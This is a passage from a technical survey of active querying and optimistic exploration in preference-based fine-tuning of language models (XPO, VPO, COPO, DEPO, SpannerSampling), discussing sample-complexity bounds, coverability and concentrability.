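Das and colleagues contrast this guarantee with a lower bound for learners that sample prompts uniformly at random. Their Theorem 3.2 describes a problem with N prompts and two responses per prompt, on which such a learner has a constant gap with high probability. On all but one prompt, the better response differs from the worse one by z = (1, 0). On the remaining prompt, the difference is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), so the better response scores α/2 higher on every prompt.

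If the learner never draws the unusual prompt and every label favours the better response, the maximum likelihood weights of length at most α are (α, 0). On the unusual prompt, these weights score the worse response α/2 higher than the better one. The proof sets α to 2 log(N − 1) so that each label is correct with probability 1 − 1/N, which makes such a run of correct labels likely. The learner then fails with probability at least 1 − 2T/N.

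With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, that is a 98% chance of failure. But the reward difference on each prompt has to be 9.2, and it grows with the logarithm of N. The learner loses 9.2 on only one prompt, so its average loss over all 10,000 is log(N − 1)/N, or about 0.0009. The result also requires T to be far below N, and Das and colleagues call the problem trivial once the learner can label every prompt. For any fixed set of prompts, the uniform learner eventually draws the unusual one and corrects its mistake, so the theorem does not show that uniform sampling converges more slowly than APO as labels accumulate.

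The theorem also provides no evidence about how much a learner loses by drawing responses from π_ref, because its "uniform learner" may choose the two responses in any way, and each prompt has only two anyway.

APO's guarantee doesn't cover this example either. The rewards are so large that κ is about N², or 100 million, which puts the bound of Theorem 4.3 far above 9.2 when T is 100. APO would still do well. Both kinds of prompt have a z of length 1, so after one label on either kind, the other is more uncertain and APO queries it next. If both labels are correct, the maximum likelihood weights equal the true ones.

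The example still partly holds if rewards are bounded, because the learner cannot identify a feature direction that is never sampled. With α fixed at 2, the true weights are (1, √3), and the better response leads by 1 on every prompt. The weights (1, −√3) predict the same lead on the common prompts, but on the unusual prompt they put the other response ahead by 2. Labels from the common prompts cannot distinguish the two weight vectors, so whichever response the learner returns for the unusual prompt is wrong under one of them. With 10,000 prompts and 1,000 uniform draws, there is a 90% chance that the learner never sees the unusual prompt.

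The benefit of choosing prompts actively depends on whether the developer cares about the worst prompt or the average one. Suppose a fraction q of prompts depend on a neglected feature. Uniform sampling gives about qT labels on those prompts, so the loss on each is at most of order 1/√(qT), and their contribution to the average is at most of order q/√(qT) = √(q/T). This never exceeds 1/√T, because rare prompts carry little weight in the average even though they get few labels. But a developer who needs good behaviour on rare prompts, such as those about medical emergencies, has a reason to choose prompts actively.

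Unlike a rare prompt, a response that is rare in the data can still have a large weight in the gap, because the best policy may give it every time even if π_ref gives it once in a million. The case for active querying is therefore much stronger for responses than for prompts.

### Choosing the queries in advance

With the simple matrix V_t, the uncertainty of a pair depends on which pairs the learner has queried and not on how annotators judged them. A learner could therefore draw up its whole list of queries before collecting a single label. Statisticians call such a list an experimental design. For any set of feature vectors ψ that span d dimensions, a theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz published in 1960 guarantees a distribution over them for which

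largest value of ψᵀM⁻¹ψ = d, where M = E[ψψᵀ].

If n labels follow a G-optimal design, the squared uncertainty is at most about d/n in every direction, without the logarithmic factor from the elliptical potential lemma. With ten perpendicular directions, the design assigns a tenth of the labels to each.

Kim and colleagues adapted this design to comparisons. When both responses in a pair come from the same distribution, the relevant quantity is how much their features vary around the average for that prompt. They therefore compute a design over responses for each prompt, subtract its average features, and use a second design to decide how often each prompt should appear. The largest value in the combined design is at most d² instead of d, and they leave open whether a better construction could reduce it to order d.

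Their algorithm then runs DPO for two rounds of n labels. In each round, half the samples come from the design. The other half use ordinary prompts with responses from the current policy, which is π_ref in the first round. The designed samples in the first round make the fitted weights accurate enough for the resulting policy to cover π*. In the second round, the samples from that policy then reduce the error in the directions that matter for π*. Theorem 4.4 states that the error falls to ε with n of order

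dR²/ε²,

apart from logarithms, if β is about 1/R and ε is at most of order 1/d. Here R limits the length of the weights, as in the analysis of on-policy DPO.

With d = 10, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, this is about 25,000 labels per round, whatever the coverage of π_ref. The corresponding bound for on-policy DPO requires at least C · log(R/ε) labels, or about 39 million if C is 10 million. The two theorems measure the error in the weights differently, so the exact numbers aren't comparable, but only the bound for on-policy DPO grows with C. The designed method also doesn't require the features to vary by a minimum amount in every direction under π*.

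This result complicates the division between fixed and active data. The designed half of the dataset is fixed, so developers keep the practical advantages of having it labelled in one batch. In linear problems, fixed data fail because they come from π_ref, and developers can correct that without adapting to the labels. The main thing a learner cannot know in advance is which pairs will be close in reward. This matters because a label on a pair with a reward difference of 5 is worth only about a thirty-eighth as much as one on an evenly matched pair with the same feature difference.

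Computing the design is harder than using it. Kim and colleagues' construction needs a separate optimisation over all possible responses to every prompt, and they leave open whether some structure in the features could remove this need. For text, the possible responses include every string of words, and a design may favour nonsensical responses because their features are unusual.

### Asking only when unsure

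A company that collects labels from live users can't choose its prompts, but it can decide when to ask for a comparison. Sekhari et al. (2023) designed a learner for this setting in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*. The learner keeps every preference function consistent with the labels so far, and for each new prompt it lists the responses that are best under at least one of these functions. If the list has only one response, the learner gives it without requesting a label. Otherwise, it picks two responses from the list and requests a label comparing them.

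At first it picks them uniformly, to learn as quickly as possible. Once its estimated regret reaches the order of √(AT), where A is the number of responses and T the number of prompts, it begins to favour responses with high estimated rewards. Apart from logarithms, Sekhari and colleagues prove that

regret ≲ min(√(AT), A²d_E/Δ) and labels ≲ min(T, A³d_E²/Δ²),

where Δ is the smallest margin by which the best response beats any other, over all prompts. The learner does not need to know Δ. With two responses, an eluder dimension of 5 and a margin of 0.5, the second bound gives about 800 labels, even if a million prompts arrive. With a margin of 0.05 it gives 80,000, and with ten responses instead of two, 10 million.

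The factor A³ makes the bound useless for text, where A is extremely large. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* removes this factor for linear rewards by having the learner request a label only if the pair's uncertainty is above a fixed threshold Γ. The elliptical potential lemma then limits the number of requests, Q. Each request adds more than Γ² to a sum that is at most 2d log(1 + Q/d), so Q is at most of order d/Γ², up to a logarithmic factor.

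In the rounds without a label, the learner picks its first response by the highest plausible reward, so this response can be worse than the best one by at most 2bΓ. Ji, He and Gu set Γ low enough to make 2bΓ smaller than Δ. Since no wrong response is within Δ of the best, the learner's choice must then be the best one. With b of order √d, this requires Γ to be of order Δ/√d, which leads to

regret ≲ d²/Δ and labels ≲ d²/Δ².

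With ten features and a margin Δ of 0.1, that is about 10,000 labels, and the number of responses affects this only through logarithmic factors. But the developer has to know Δ to set the threshold, and Ji, He and Gu suggest trying several values.

Both results depend on a margin that text is unlikely to have, since many prompts have two excellent answers of nearly equal quality. Sekhari and colleagues prove that any learner that keeps its worst-case regret at order √(AT) must request a label in a constant fraction of the rounds on some problem with a margin of √(A/T). They extend their upper bound to problems without a uniform margin by counting the prompts on which the best two responses are close, but this helps only if such prompts are rare.

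A developer who can tolerate a small loss does not need the margin. Setting 2bΓ equal to an acceptable loss ε keeps the loss below ε in every round where the learner does not request a label, and the learner stops asking about near-ties once the remaining error is too small to matter. The same argument limits the number of labels to about d²/ε², the rate that APO achieves when it can choose its prompts.

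### Choosing the second response

A comparison needs two responses, and active methods differ in how they choose the second. Mehta and colleagues draw it at random, as do Ji, He and Gu. Das and colleagues object that a random response will almost always lose, so the label reveals little. For example, if the random response's reward is lower by 5, the first response wins 99.3% of the time.

The objection affects the number of labels more than the rate, since Ji, He and Gu obtain their bound with a uniformly random second response. Das and colleagues also criticise Mehta and colleagues for assuming that the reward and a response's average chance of beating a random opponent are both linear in the same features. The Bradley-Terry model generally violates this assumption because the sigmoid is curved. The assumption holds trivially if every prompt-response pair has its own feature, but d is then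 so large that the bound is useless.

APO avoids random opponents by choosing both responses for their joint uncertainty, so both may be poor. In the two-policy method of Xiong and colleagues, only one of the two responses carries this risk. According to Kim and colleagues, the theoretical version of that method needs about d/ε² labels per round and at least on the order of d rounds, and must recompute the second policy after each round.

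A learner that acts over many steps in an uncertain environment, such as a robot, can't directly choose two outcomes to compare. It has to find policies that lead to them, and Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that finding the two policies with the largest uncertainty is computationally intractable even in small problems. They use random sampling instead. In each round, the learner draws reward weights from a normal distribution that is widest in the directions the labels cover least. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a good policy for those weights, and compares one outcome of this policy with one outcome of the previous round's policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret grows as √(κd³T), so average regret still falls as 1/√T, but with d^(3/2) in place of d.

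### When there are only a few options

Active choice helps much less when uniform sampling already covers everything. In prompt routing, a developer has several finished language models and wants to send each prompt to the one that will answer it best. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, study how to learn a routing rule from comparisons. Prompts arrive at random, the learner picks two models, and an annotator compares their answers. Five models form only ten pairs, so uniform sampling gives each pair a tenth of the labels. Choosing a model uniformly also gives a concentrability coefficient of at most 5 for every possible routing rule.

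After an initial phase of uniform sampling, the method of Roy and colleagues picks each pair of models with probability proportional to m(1 − m), where m is the estimated chance that one model beats the other on the current prompt. This quantity is the variance of the label, which is 0.25 for evenly matched models and 0.09 when one of them wins 90% of the time. If models A and B are equally good and both beat C 95% of the time, the method compares A with B in 72% of rounds instead of 33%, so it needs less than half as many rounds to collect a given number of labels on the hardest pair.

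The variance m(1 − m) stays high for evenly matched models even after thousands of comparisons, whereas U_t(z) falls with every label in the relevant direction. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their rule ignores how many labels each pair already has and that it never completely stops testing a model that is clearly worse.

Their theory requires every win probability to lie between δ and 1 − δ. It allows flexible reward estimates, including some neural networks, and corrects for preferences that violate the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that for any sampling rule, active or not, there is a problem on which the expected gap is at least of order √(D/T), where D measures the complexity of the set of routing rules. Their method matches this rate up to logarithmic factors.

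Uniform sampling can reach the same rate, because a learner that samples uniformly can imitate any active rule. In each round, it works out which pair the active rule would choose and discards the label unless it drew that pair. Five models form ten pairs, so it keeps one label in ten and needs about ten times as many labels as the active rule. Active choice can reduce the number of labels by a factor of at most about 10, and the error by a factor of at most about 3.2, but it cannot improve the rate.

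The constants in Roy and colleagues' bounds are far too loose to show how much of this possible gain their rule achieves. For five models and δ = 0.05, one term in the upper bound is multiplied by about 7 billion. In their simulations, though, the active rule performs better in many settings.

The imitation argument also applies to language model responses drawn from π_ref, but imitation can then require far more labels. The learner keeps a label only when π_ref happens to produce the pair the active rule would have chosen. If the probability of producing that pair is one in a billion, imitating the active rule takes a billion times as many labels.

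## The case for optimism about untried responses

Querying the most uncertain comparison requires a known feature vector for every response. When a large neural network represents the policy, nobody knows features in which human judgements are linear, and computing confidence intervals for the network is impractical. The learner can reduce its dependence on π_ref without an explicit measure of uncertainty by acting on the most favourable reward function that is still consistent with the labels, a principle theorists call optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner's responses then earn a high reward if that function is right, and labels on them correct the function if it is wrong.

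In the earlier example, response A won 700 of 1,000 comparisons with a baseline, response B won both of its two, and the pessimistic learner returned A. An optimistic learner compares the upper confidence limits on their chances of winning, about 0.72 for A and 1 for B, so it tries B. If B wins only 20 of its next 50 comparisons, its upper limit falls to about 0.54 and the learner switches to A.

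The guarantee for optimism mirrors the one for pessimism. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, derive it for linear rewards. Let J_up(π) be the highest value that any plausible reward gives a policy, w the width of the confidence set, and U(π) the uncertainty of the policy's average features. If π̂ is the policy with the highest J_up, then

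J(π̂) ≥ J_up(π̂) − 2w · U(π̂) ≥ J_up(π*) − 2w · U(π̂) ≥ J(π*) − 2w · U(π̂).

With optimism, the bound depends on U(π̂), the uncertainty of the learner's own policy, rather than on U(π*) as it does with pessimism. This is a disadvantage when the dataset is fixed, because π̂ may favour the responses that the data cover worst. But an online learner can sample its next responses from π̂, and suitable comparisons with them reduce U(π̂).

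### One round of XPO

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, is optimistic without computing a confidence set. It starts from π_ref with no labels and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a prompt x, one response y from the current policy, and one response ỹ from π_ref.
2. Obtain a preference label for the pair and add it to the data.
3. Update the policy to the one in the class Π that minimises L_DPO(π) + α · Σ log π(ỹ_i|x_i), where the sum runs over all the reference responses drawn so far.

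The class Π contains every policy the learner can choose, such as every setting of a language model's weights. After T rounds, the learner returns whichever of its policies has the highest value under the penalised objective. Developers can estimate this value on held-out data.

With α = 0, the update is ordinary DPO. A positive α lowers the loss of policies that make the reference policy's responses less likely. Because probabilities add up to one, these policies must make other responses more likely. The DPO part of the loss limits which ones, because it penalizes policies that contradict the labels. The theory also allows larger batches with fewer updates, which is how developers usually train language models.

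### Why the added term produces optimism

For each prompt, the highest value that any policy can reach under the penalised objective is V*(x) = β log Z(x). The earlier formula for the reward therefore becomes

β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = r(x,y) − V*(x) for every response y.

Any other policy π that gives the same responses positive probability is also the best policy for some reward function r_π, which its probabilities determine up to a constant for each prompt. The same identity holds for r_π and its best value V_π. Rearranging it for a reference response ỹ gives

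V_π(x) = r_π(x,ỹ) + β log π_ref(ỹ|x) − β log π(ỹ|x).

Requiring the average of r_π over π_ref's responses to be zero fixes the constant. Once the right-hand side is averaged over ỹ, only its last term still depends on π, so lowering the log-probability of the reference responses is equivalent to raising V_π. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, XPO picks the one whose implied reward allows the highest value.

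Fixing the reward's additive constant is essential, because a learner given a bonus for a high best value can otherwise raise that bonus by adding the same number to every reward, which changes neither the fit to the labels nor the resulting policy. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that, under a KL penalty, simply adding this bonus when fitting the reward produces exactly the same policies as using no bonus. The log-probability term in XPO does not have this defect. It pushes hardest against the responses that π_ref gives most often, which satisfies the paper's condition for optimism.

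Suppose, for example, that π_ref gives response A 99.99% of the time and response B 0.01% of the time, β is 0.1, and the policies in Π allow implied reward differences of up to 1. The first pair almost certainly compares A with itself, in which case the DPO loss is the same for every policy. Any positive α then breaks the tie in favour of the policy with the highest implied reward for B, so the next policy gives B about 69% of the time. Under fixed sampling from π_ref, only about one pair in 5,000 would contain both responses.

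The second round therefore probably compares B with A. If annotators keep preferring B, the learner has found a better response. If they keep preferring A, each label increases the DPO loss of the policies that favour B, until the learner stops choosing them. Drawing ỹ from π_ref matters because the optimistic guess is about B's reward relative to A's, which only a comparison of the two can test.

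### Coverability and concentrability

The number of such guesses that a learner may have to test depends on the policy class. Coverability takes the all-policy concentrability coefficient for a class Π and replaces π_ref with the best possible sampling distribution μ:

C_cov(Π) = min over μ of [ the largest π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all y and all π in Π ].

The learner doesn't need to know μ or sample from it, because μ appears only in the analysis.

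For a single prompt, the best μ gives each response a probability proportional to the highest probability that any policy in Π gives it. Coverability is then the sum of those highest probabilities:

C_cov(Π) = Σ_y max over π in Π of π(y|x).

With many prompts, coverability is the average of this sum over the prompts. It is at most the number of responses or the number of policies, whichever is smaller, and it is lower when the policies overlap. If each of 1,000 policies always gives a different response, the class has a coverability of 1,000. If they all give the same response 90% of the time and each gives its own response the other 10%, coverability falls to 0.9 + 1,000 × 0.1 = 100.9.

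With only two responses, coverability is therefore at most 2, but concentrability has no such limit. Suppose π_ref gives the better response with probability e^(−1/(8β)), as in the earlier example where online DPO may never sample it. The ratio is then close to e^(1/(8β)) for a policy that almost always gives the better response.

| KL weight β | Concentrability of π_ref | Coverability |
|---|---|---|
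| 0.05 | 12 | at most 2 |
| 0.02 | 520 | at most 2 |
| 0.01 | 270,000 | at most 2 |
| 0.005 | 72 billion | at most 2 |

### The guarantee for XPO

Theorem 3.1 of Xie and colleagues states that, for a suitable α and with probability at least 1 − δ,

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≲ (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √(C_cov(Π) · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T).

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and V_max limits how far they can depart from π_ref. The factor e^(2R_max) comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Apart from the factors for the reward range and V_max, and logarithms of T, a target error of ε requires about

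C_cov(Π) · log|Π| / ε²

labels. With 1,000 policies, two responses and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,400 labels. Replacing coverability with the concentrability coefficient for β = 0.01 would make it about 185 million. The omitted factors are not small: with R_max and V_max both equal to 1, they multiply the number of labels by about 220.

Since the bound contains no explicit factor of e^(1/β), β can be so small that the KL penalty hardly matters. If π_ref gives the best response once in a million times, a policy that always gives it incurs a penalty of β · log(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. At β = 0.001 the penalty is about 0.014, so a bound on the penalised gap is almost a bound on the lost reward.

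### From past errors to future errors

The proof starts by splitting the gap into an optimism term and a reward-error term. Leave out the prompt and let

Δ_π(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − r(y).

The difference Δ_π(y) − Δ_π(ỹ) is the error in the reward difference that π implies for two responses. By the identity above, Δ equals −V* for every response when the policy is π*, so π* has no such errors. For any policy, J_β(π) is the average of −Δ_π(y) over its own responses. Combining these facts gives

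J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = E_ref[β log π(ỹ) − β log π*(ỹ)] + E[Δ_π(y) − Δ_π(ỹ)],

with y from π and ỹ from π_ref. The expectation over π_ref is the optimism term, which is negative when π's implied value is higher than the true best value. The remaining expectation is the average reward error on the kind of pair that XPO collects.

At each update, XPO approximately minimises the optimism term plus a multiple of the mean squared reward error on past pairs. This sum is zero for π*, so apart from sampling noise it is at most zero for the policy XPO selects. XPO can therefore select a policy with a noticeable error on past pairs only if the policy's optimism term is negative enough to offset that error.

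The proof then has to relate the new policy's error on its own responses to its error on earlier ones. Let M_t(y) = π₁(y) + … + π_{t−1}(y), which is the number of times the earlier policies would be expected to produce y. If err(y) is the root mean square reward error for y against a reference response, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

E_{π_t}[err] ≤ √(Σ_y π_t(y)²/M_t(y)) · √(Σ_y M_t(y) · err(y)²).

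The square root containing err covers past pairs, where the DPO loss and the optimism term control the error. The other square root is large only when the new policy favours responses that earlier policies rarely gave, which cannot continue for long. By the definition of coverability, π_t(y) is at most C_cov · μ(y). Once M_t(y) reaches that level, the ratios π_t(y)/M_t(y) sum to only about log T over T rounds, and the rounds before then contribute a total of order C_cov. Since μ sums to one over all responses, the sum of π_t(y)²/M_t(y) over all responses and rounds is of order C_cov · log T.

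This argument comes from *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* and plays the same role as the elliptical potential lemma, with coverability in place of the number of features. The average gap over T rounds is then of order √(C_cov · log|Π|/T), apart from the other factors in the theorem, and the gap for the best of the learner's policies is no larger than this average.

### Conditions on the policy class and the optimiser

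The theorem assumes that Π contains π*, the best policy under the penalised objective. It also assumes that |log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))| is at most V_max/β for every policy in Π and every response. Developers can check this bound on particular responses, but not on all of them. Without the bound, if every label so far compared A with itself, optimism could make the loss arbitrarily low by pushing A's probability towards zero. The bound also rules out responses to which π_ref gives probability zero, so XPO can only find responses that are possible under π_ref, though they may be very rare.

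The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of its loss in every round, so it gives no guarantee for the policy that gradient descent finds. The exact minimum is hard to find because the added term makes the loss non-convex. For linear softmax policies, the DPO loss is convex in the weights, but log π(ỹ|x) is concave, and the sum can have several local minima. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to become harder as β approaches zero, which is where exploration matters most. Still, the loss is differentiable, so developers can train a language model on it with ordinary gradient methods, whereas many earlier optimistic algorithms required constrained, non-differentiable optimisation that nobody could carry out at this scale.

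The α in the theorem depends on C_cov, which nobody knows for a real language model, so in practice developers have to tune α.

### When coverability is large

Coverability can be as large as the number of possible responses. The two are nearly equal if Π contains, for each response, a policy that almost always gives it. For text, both then grow exponentially with response length.

The limit on probability ratios caps both coverability and concentrability at e^(V_max/β). Suppose π_ref spreads its probability evenly over about a billion responses, V_max is 1, β is 0.05, and Π contains every policy within the limit. For any given response, some policy in Π then produces it about 45% of the time. Coverability and concentrability are both about 490 million, so optimism does not improve the bound. Optimism improves the bound a lot when π_ref puts most of its probability on a few responses and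 very little on a few others, or when the policies in Π overlap heavily.

Optimism is difficult to apply to text in practice because an optimistic learner treats any untried response, including nonsense, as possibly excellent. It has to rule these responses out one by one unless a label on one response changes the policy's estimate of others. Xie and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem with a more general measure, the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which accounts for such generalisation. Under this version, the number of labels needed is polynomial for problems with linear structure. Nobody has shown that coverability or this more general measure is small for the policies that a large language model can represent.

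### What the optimistic response should compete against

Several groups published similar ideas at about the same time. In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO), Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) fit a reward with a bonus for the value that the best policy achieves under it. They fix the reward's additive constant by requiring the average reward of a chosen calibration policy to be zero. VPO then adds a term to the DPO loss, based on the learned policy's average log-probability on responses from the calibration policy. If the calibration policy is π_ref, this term has the same form as XPO's. Reversing its sign makes the learner pessimistic, as in the methods for fixed data.

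In a simulation with ten responses and β = 1, VPO had slightly more regret than plain maximum likelihood over the first 100 rounds and less in the long run, as one would expect from a method that explores in early rounds.

Unlike XPO, VPO draws both responses from the current policy. Its regret bound for linear rewards is of order

e^(2B + B/β) · √(κ_cal · dT),

where B limits the length of the reward weights and κ_cal is the largest probability ratio between the calibration policy and π_ref. For B = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 163,000.

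*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows with a counterexample that the exponential dependence comes from VPO itself, not just from the proof. π_ref chooses uniformly among three responses with rewards 1, 0 and 0, so coverage is excellent. Suppose the calibration policy always gives the best response, and the first pair happens not to contain it. VPO is then optimistic about how far the two bad responses might exceed the best one, so it favours both of them. Its next pairs compare the bad responses with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the best one. With probability at least 0.16, the gap stays at 1/2 or more for up to ½ · exp(R_max/β) rounds, which is about 11,000 rounds for R_max = 1 and β = 0.1.

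XPO avoids this problem by comparing the optimistic response with one from π_ref. But Li and Yan point out that a fixed opponent can also be a poor choice. If π_ref mostly gives bad responses, good and excellent ones both beat them nearly every time, so the labels barely help distinguish good from excellent. This gets worse as the reward range grows.

They therefore use the latest policy as the calibration policy and compare its responses with those of the previous policy, so the opponent improves during training. For a finite list of responses, they prove that regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with an exponent of 0.52 at β = 0.1. The other factors in the regret bound include powers of the number of responses, so the result does not yet apply to text.

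The choice of opponent also matters when preferences can be cyclic and no hidden reward exists. The method in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) searches for opponents that expose poorly covered parts of the comparison, and adds a regulariser to stabilise the policy updates. Its regret bound does not depend exponentially on the KL weight, whereas the bounds for standard iterative methods in this setting can.

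### Bonuses based on past labels

XPO's added term doesn't depend on how many labels a response already has. Past data affect the objective only through the DPO loss. Bai and colleagues object that such methods rely on the language model's probabilities instead of measuring how well the data support the reward. Their algorithm, count-based online preference optimization (COPO), adds an explicit bonus for rarely seen responses.

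They start from linear rewards and add the uncertainty U(π) to the estimated value, with a plus sign where the pessimistic method has a minus. If every prompt-response pair has its own feature, this bonus becomes the policy's average of

1/√(N(x,y) + λ),

where N(x,y) is the number of times the pair appears in the data. With λ = 1, the bonus is 1 for a new response and 0.1 for one that has appeared 99 times.

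Exact counts are useless for text, since almost every long response is new. COPO instead estimates counts with a coin-flipping network. Each time a response appears in the data, the algorithm assigns it a fresh vector of random +1s and −1s and trains a small network to predict that vector from the language model's internal representation of the response. For a response that has appeared m times, the best prediction is the average of its m vectors, whose entries have a mean square of about 1/m. Because the network generalises, a new response that resembles many old ones also gets a small bonus.

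Bai and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, regret grows as d√T for linear rewards with known features and one new pair per round. COPO, the algorithm they run, replaces both the linear reward and the exact uncertainty with neural networks, so the theorem motivates the algorithm but does not cover it. COPO also uses each round's policy as the reference for the next, so departures from the original π_ref can compound, a problem Kim and colleagues warn about.

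Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, bring back the pairwise uncertainty U_t(z) from active querying. Their algorithm, DEPO, takes its features from the last layer of a frozen language model. It averages the layer's output over the tokens of a response and projects the result to 512 dimensions. The bonus is the average of

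σ( β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − β log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] + b_t ),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a sampling policy, and b_t is a multiple of U_t(z) for that pair. This is an optimistic estimate of the chance that y beats y′.

Computing this average exactly would require new samples throughout training, so the practical version adds a simpler bonus, σ(u + b_t), only for sampled responses already in the data, where u is β times the response's log-probability ratio. If the policy has made a response much less likely, so that u = −2, an uncertainty of b_t = 1 raises the slope of the sigmoid from 0.105 to 0.197, and training pushes the response's probability back up almost twice as strongly. This can prevent a few unlucky labels from ruling out a response, but a response that has never appeared gets no direct bonus.

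The theory for DEPO assumes that the reward is linear in the chosen features, which XPO does not assume. It bounds preference regret, the gap between how often the best policy's responses would beat the sampling policy's and how often the learner's responses do. Apart from terms for the reward class and the size of the weights, the bound grows as d√T in general. If the variance of the feature differences is at least γ in every direction, it grows as √(dT/γ) instead, plus a term that does not depend on T.

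Zhang and colleagues present this as an improvement for tasks with diverse data. But they assume that each feature difference has length at most 1, so the variances in d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, and γ cannot exceed 1/d. The expression √(dT/γ) is therefore smallest at γ = 1/d, where it equals d√T. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the theorem gives no better rate for diverse data, so the case for the bonus depends on its experimental results.

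## What bounds for active querying still depend on

Active querying can remove π_ref's concentrability coefficient from the number of labels a learner needs. But annotators can judge a rare response only after something has generated it, and the label count doesn't include that work, so active querying largely moves the coverage problem from labelling to generation. The number of labels still depends on how lopsided the comparisons are and on whether the learner's reward model is correct.

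### The cost of generating a rare response

Foster and colleagues measure labels, sampling calls and running time separately. The label count is the number of responses whose reward the learner queries. The number of sampling calls is the number of responses drawn from a model, whether or not their rewards are queried. Running time includes sampling and the computation between draws, such as fitting a policy. The labels are numerical rewards; the algorithm also works with comparisons, but the label count then gains a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range.

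In this framework, each sampling call returns one response and its feature vector, and the learner knows the features only of responses it has sampled. The learner can sample from π_ref or, in a more permissive version, from any linear softmax policy. The lower bound holds even in the more permissive version.

The proof uses one prompt with Y possible responses. A single hidden response has reward 1 and all the others have reward 0. The reference policy nearly always gives the same worthless response and very occasionally gives the hidden one. The learner can ask for labels on arbitrary responses until it hits the right one, or draw from π_ref until the hidden response appears. It can also guess a weight vector that makes the hidden response more likely and draw from the resulting policy. This works only if the vector points almost exactly the right way, which a random guess in many dimensions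 almost never does. Theorem 2.1 states that any learner needs either at least Y/8 labels or a number of sampling calls of order

min(C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2)),

where C limits the whole-response ratio π*/π_ref. Suppose C is 10,000 and β is 0.05. The second term is then about 22,000. The third is 4.7 million for d = 12,288, the feature dimension of GPT-3, so the learner needs on the order of 10,000 draws. With the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA 7B, the third term is only about 170, and the theorem guarantees very little.

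XPO's label bound, which does not contain C, is consistent with this result. The exact minimum of XPO's loss depends on the features of responses the learner has never drawn, and the bound does not count the work needed to find that minimum.

### Drawing many responses and labelling few

Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, pays for coverage in sampling calls instead of labels. It has two phases:

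1. For each prompt, the learner draws pairs from π_ref and computes each pair's uncertainty from its features. When it finds a pair above a fixed threshold, it asks for the rewards of both responses and moves on to the next prompt.
2. The learner fits a reward to all its labels. For each new prompt, it draws one response from π_ref and one from an improved policy, asks for both rewards, and refits.

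As with the threshold rule of Ji, He and Gu, the number of pairs labelled in the first phase is at most about d divided by the squared threshold, however many pairs the learner draws. Drawing more pairs makes the learner less likely to miss a feature direction that π* uses, and drawing a pair does not require labelling it.

The improved policy multiplies π_ref by an exponential of the estimated reward, as usual, but it treats a reward difference as zero if the pair's uncertainty is above the threshold. This truncation prevents an overestimated reward for an unfamiliar response from taking the policy much further from π_ref than π* is. For most prompts, the truncated policy gives no response more than about C times as often as π_ref does. The learner can therefore sample from the policy by rejection sampling, which takes about C draws from π_ref per accepted response and accepts each draw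 with a probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated reward.

For a target error ε below β, Theorem 3.1 gives

labels ≲ R_max² · d²/(βε) and sampling calls ≲ C · (R_max²/β²) · (labels)²,

apart from logarithms. With d = 10, R_max = 1, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 100,000 labels whatever C is. But if C is 10,000, the second bound is 10¹⁶ sampling calls, compared with at most 10,000 in the lower bound. The two bounds agree on how the cost grows with C and differ enormously in everything else. Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or analysis could close this difference.

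SpannerSampling also requires extra generation after training, because it returns a procedure that draws about C responses from π_ref for each answer it gives a user, rather than an ordinary language model. The learner also needs a value for C in advance to set its acceptance rule, but developers usually cannot measure C.

### Exploration through training alone

DPO and XPO explore by training a policy and drawing responses from it without filtering. Foster and colleagues proved a limit on this approach under the randomised exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even with random guessing. If the conjecture holds, no method that draws every queried response from a linear softmax policy can always keep both its label count polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε and its running time polynomial in d, 1/ε and e^(1/β).

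The proof encodes a logical formula in the features. Each response corresponds to a clause, and a policy gives useful responses noticeably often only if its weights satisfy many clauses, so finding such weights amounts to solving a satisfiability problem. SpannerSampling avoids this search by drawing responses from π_ref and selecting the useful ones, and its running time stays within the limit because C is at most e^(1/β) when R_max is 1. The theorem confirms that no algorithm can minimise XPO's loss efficiently on every problem, as Xie and colleagues had suspected. This result concerns the hardest problems, so gradient training may still work well enough on real language models.

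Generation takes far fewer draws if the learner can resume from a partial response. Suppose a good response has 20 tokens and π_ref picks the right next token half the time. A complete draw is right about once in a million attempts. If the learner could keep each good beginning and redraw only the next token, it would need about 40 draws. But the labels apply to complete responses, so the learner has to work out which beginnings are good. Foster and colleagues' multi-turn algorithm does this by learning from the last token backwards. The number of sampling calls grows as a power of the largest probability ratio for a single next token, which is 2 in this example, instead of the whole-response ratio of 2²⁰.

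The multi-turn result requires π* to have a linear softmax form at every token. Linear rewards for complete responses do not guarantee this, because the value of a token depends on what may follow it. The exponents in the bound are also much worse than those in SpannerSampling's, and Foster and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept.

### Choosing from a fixed pool

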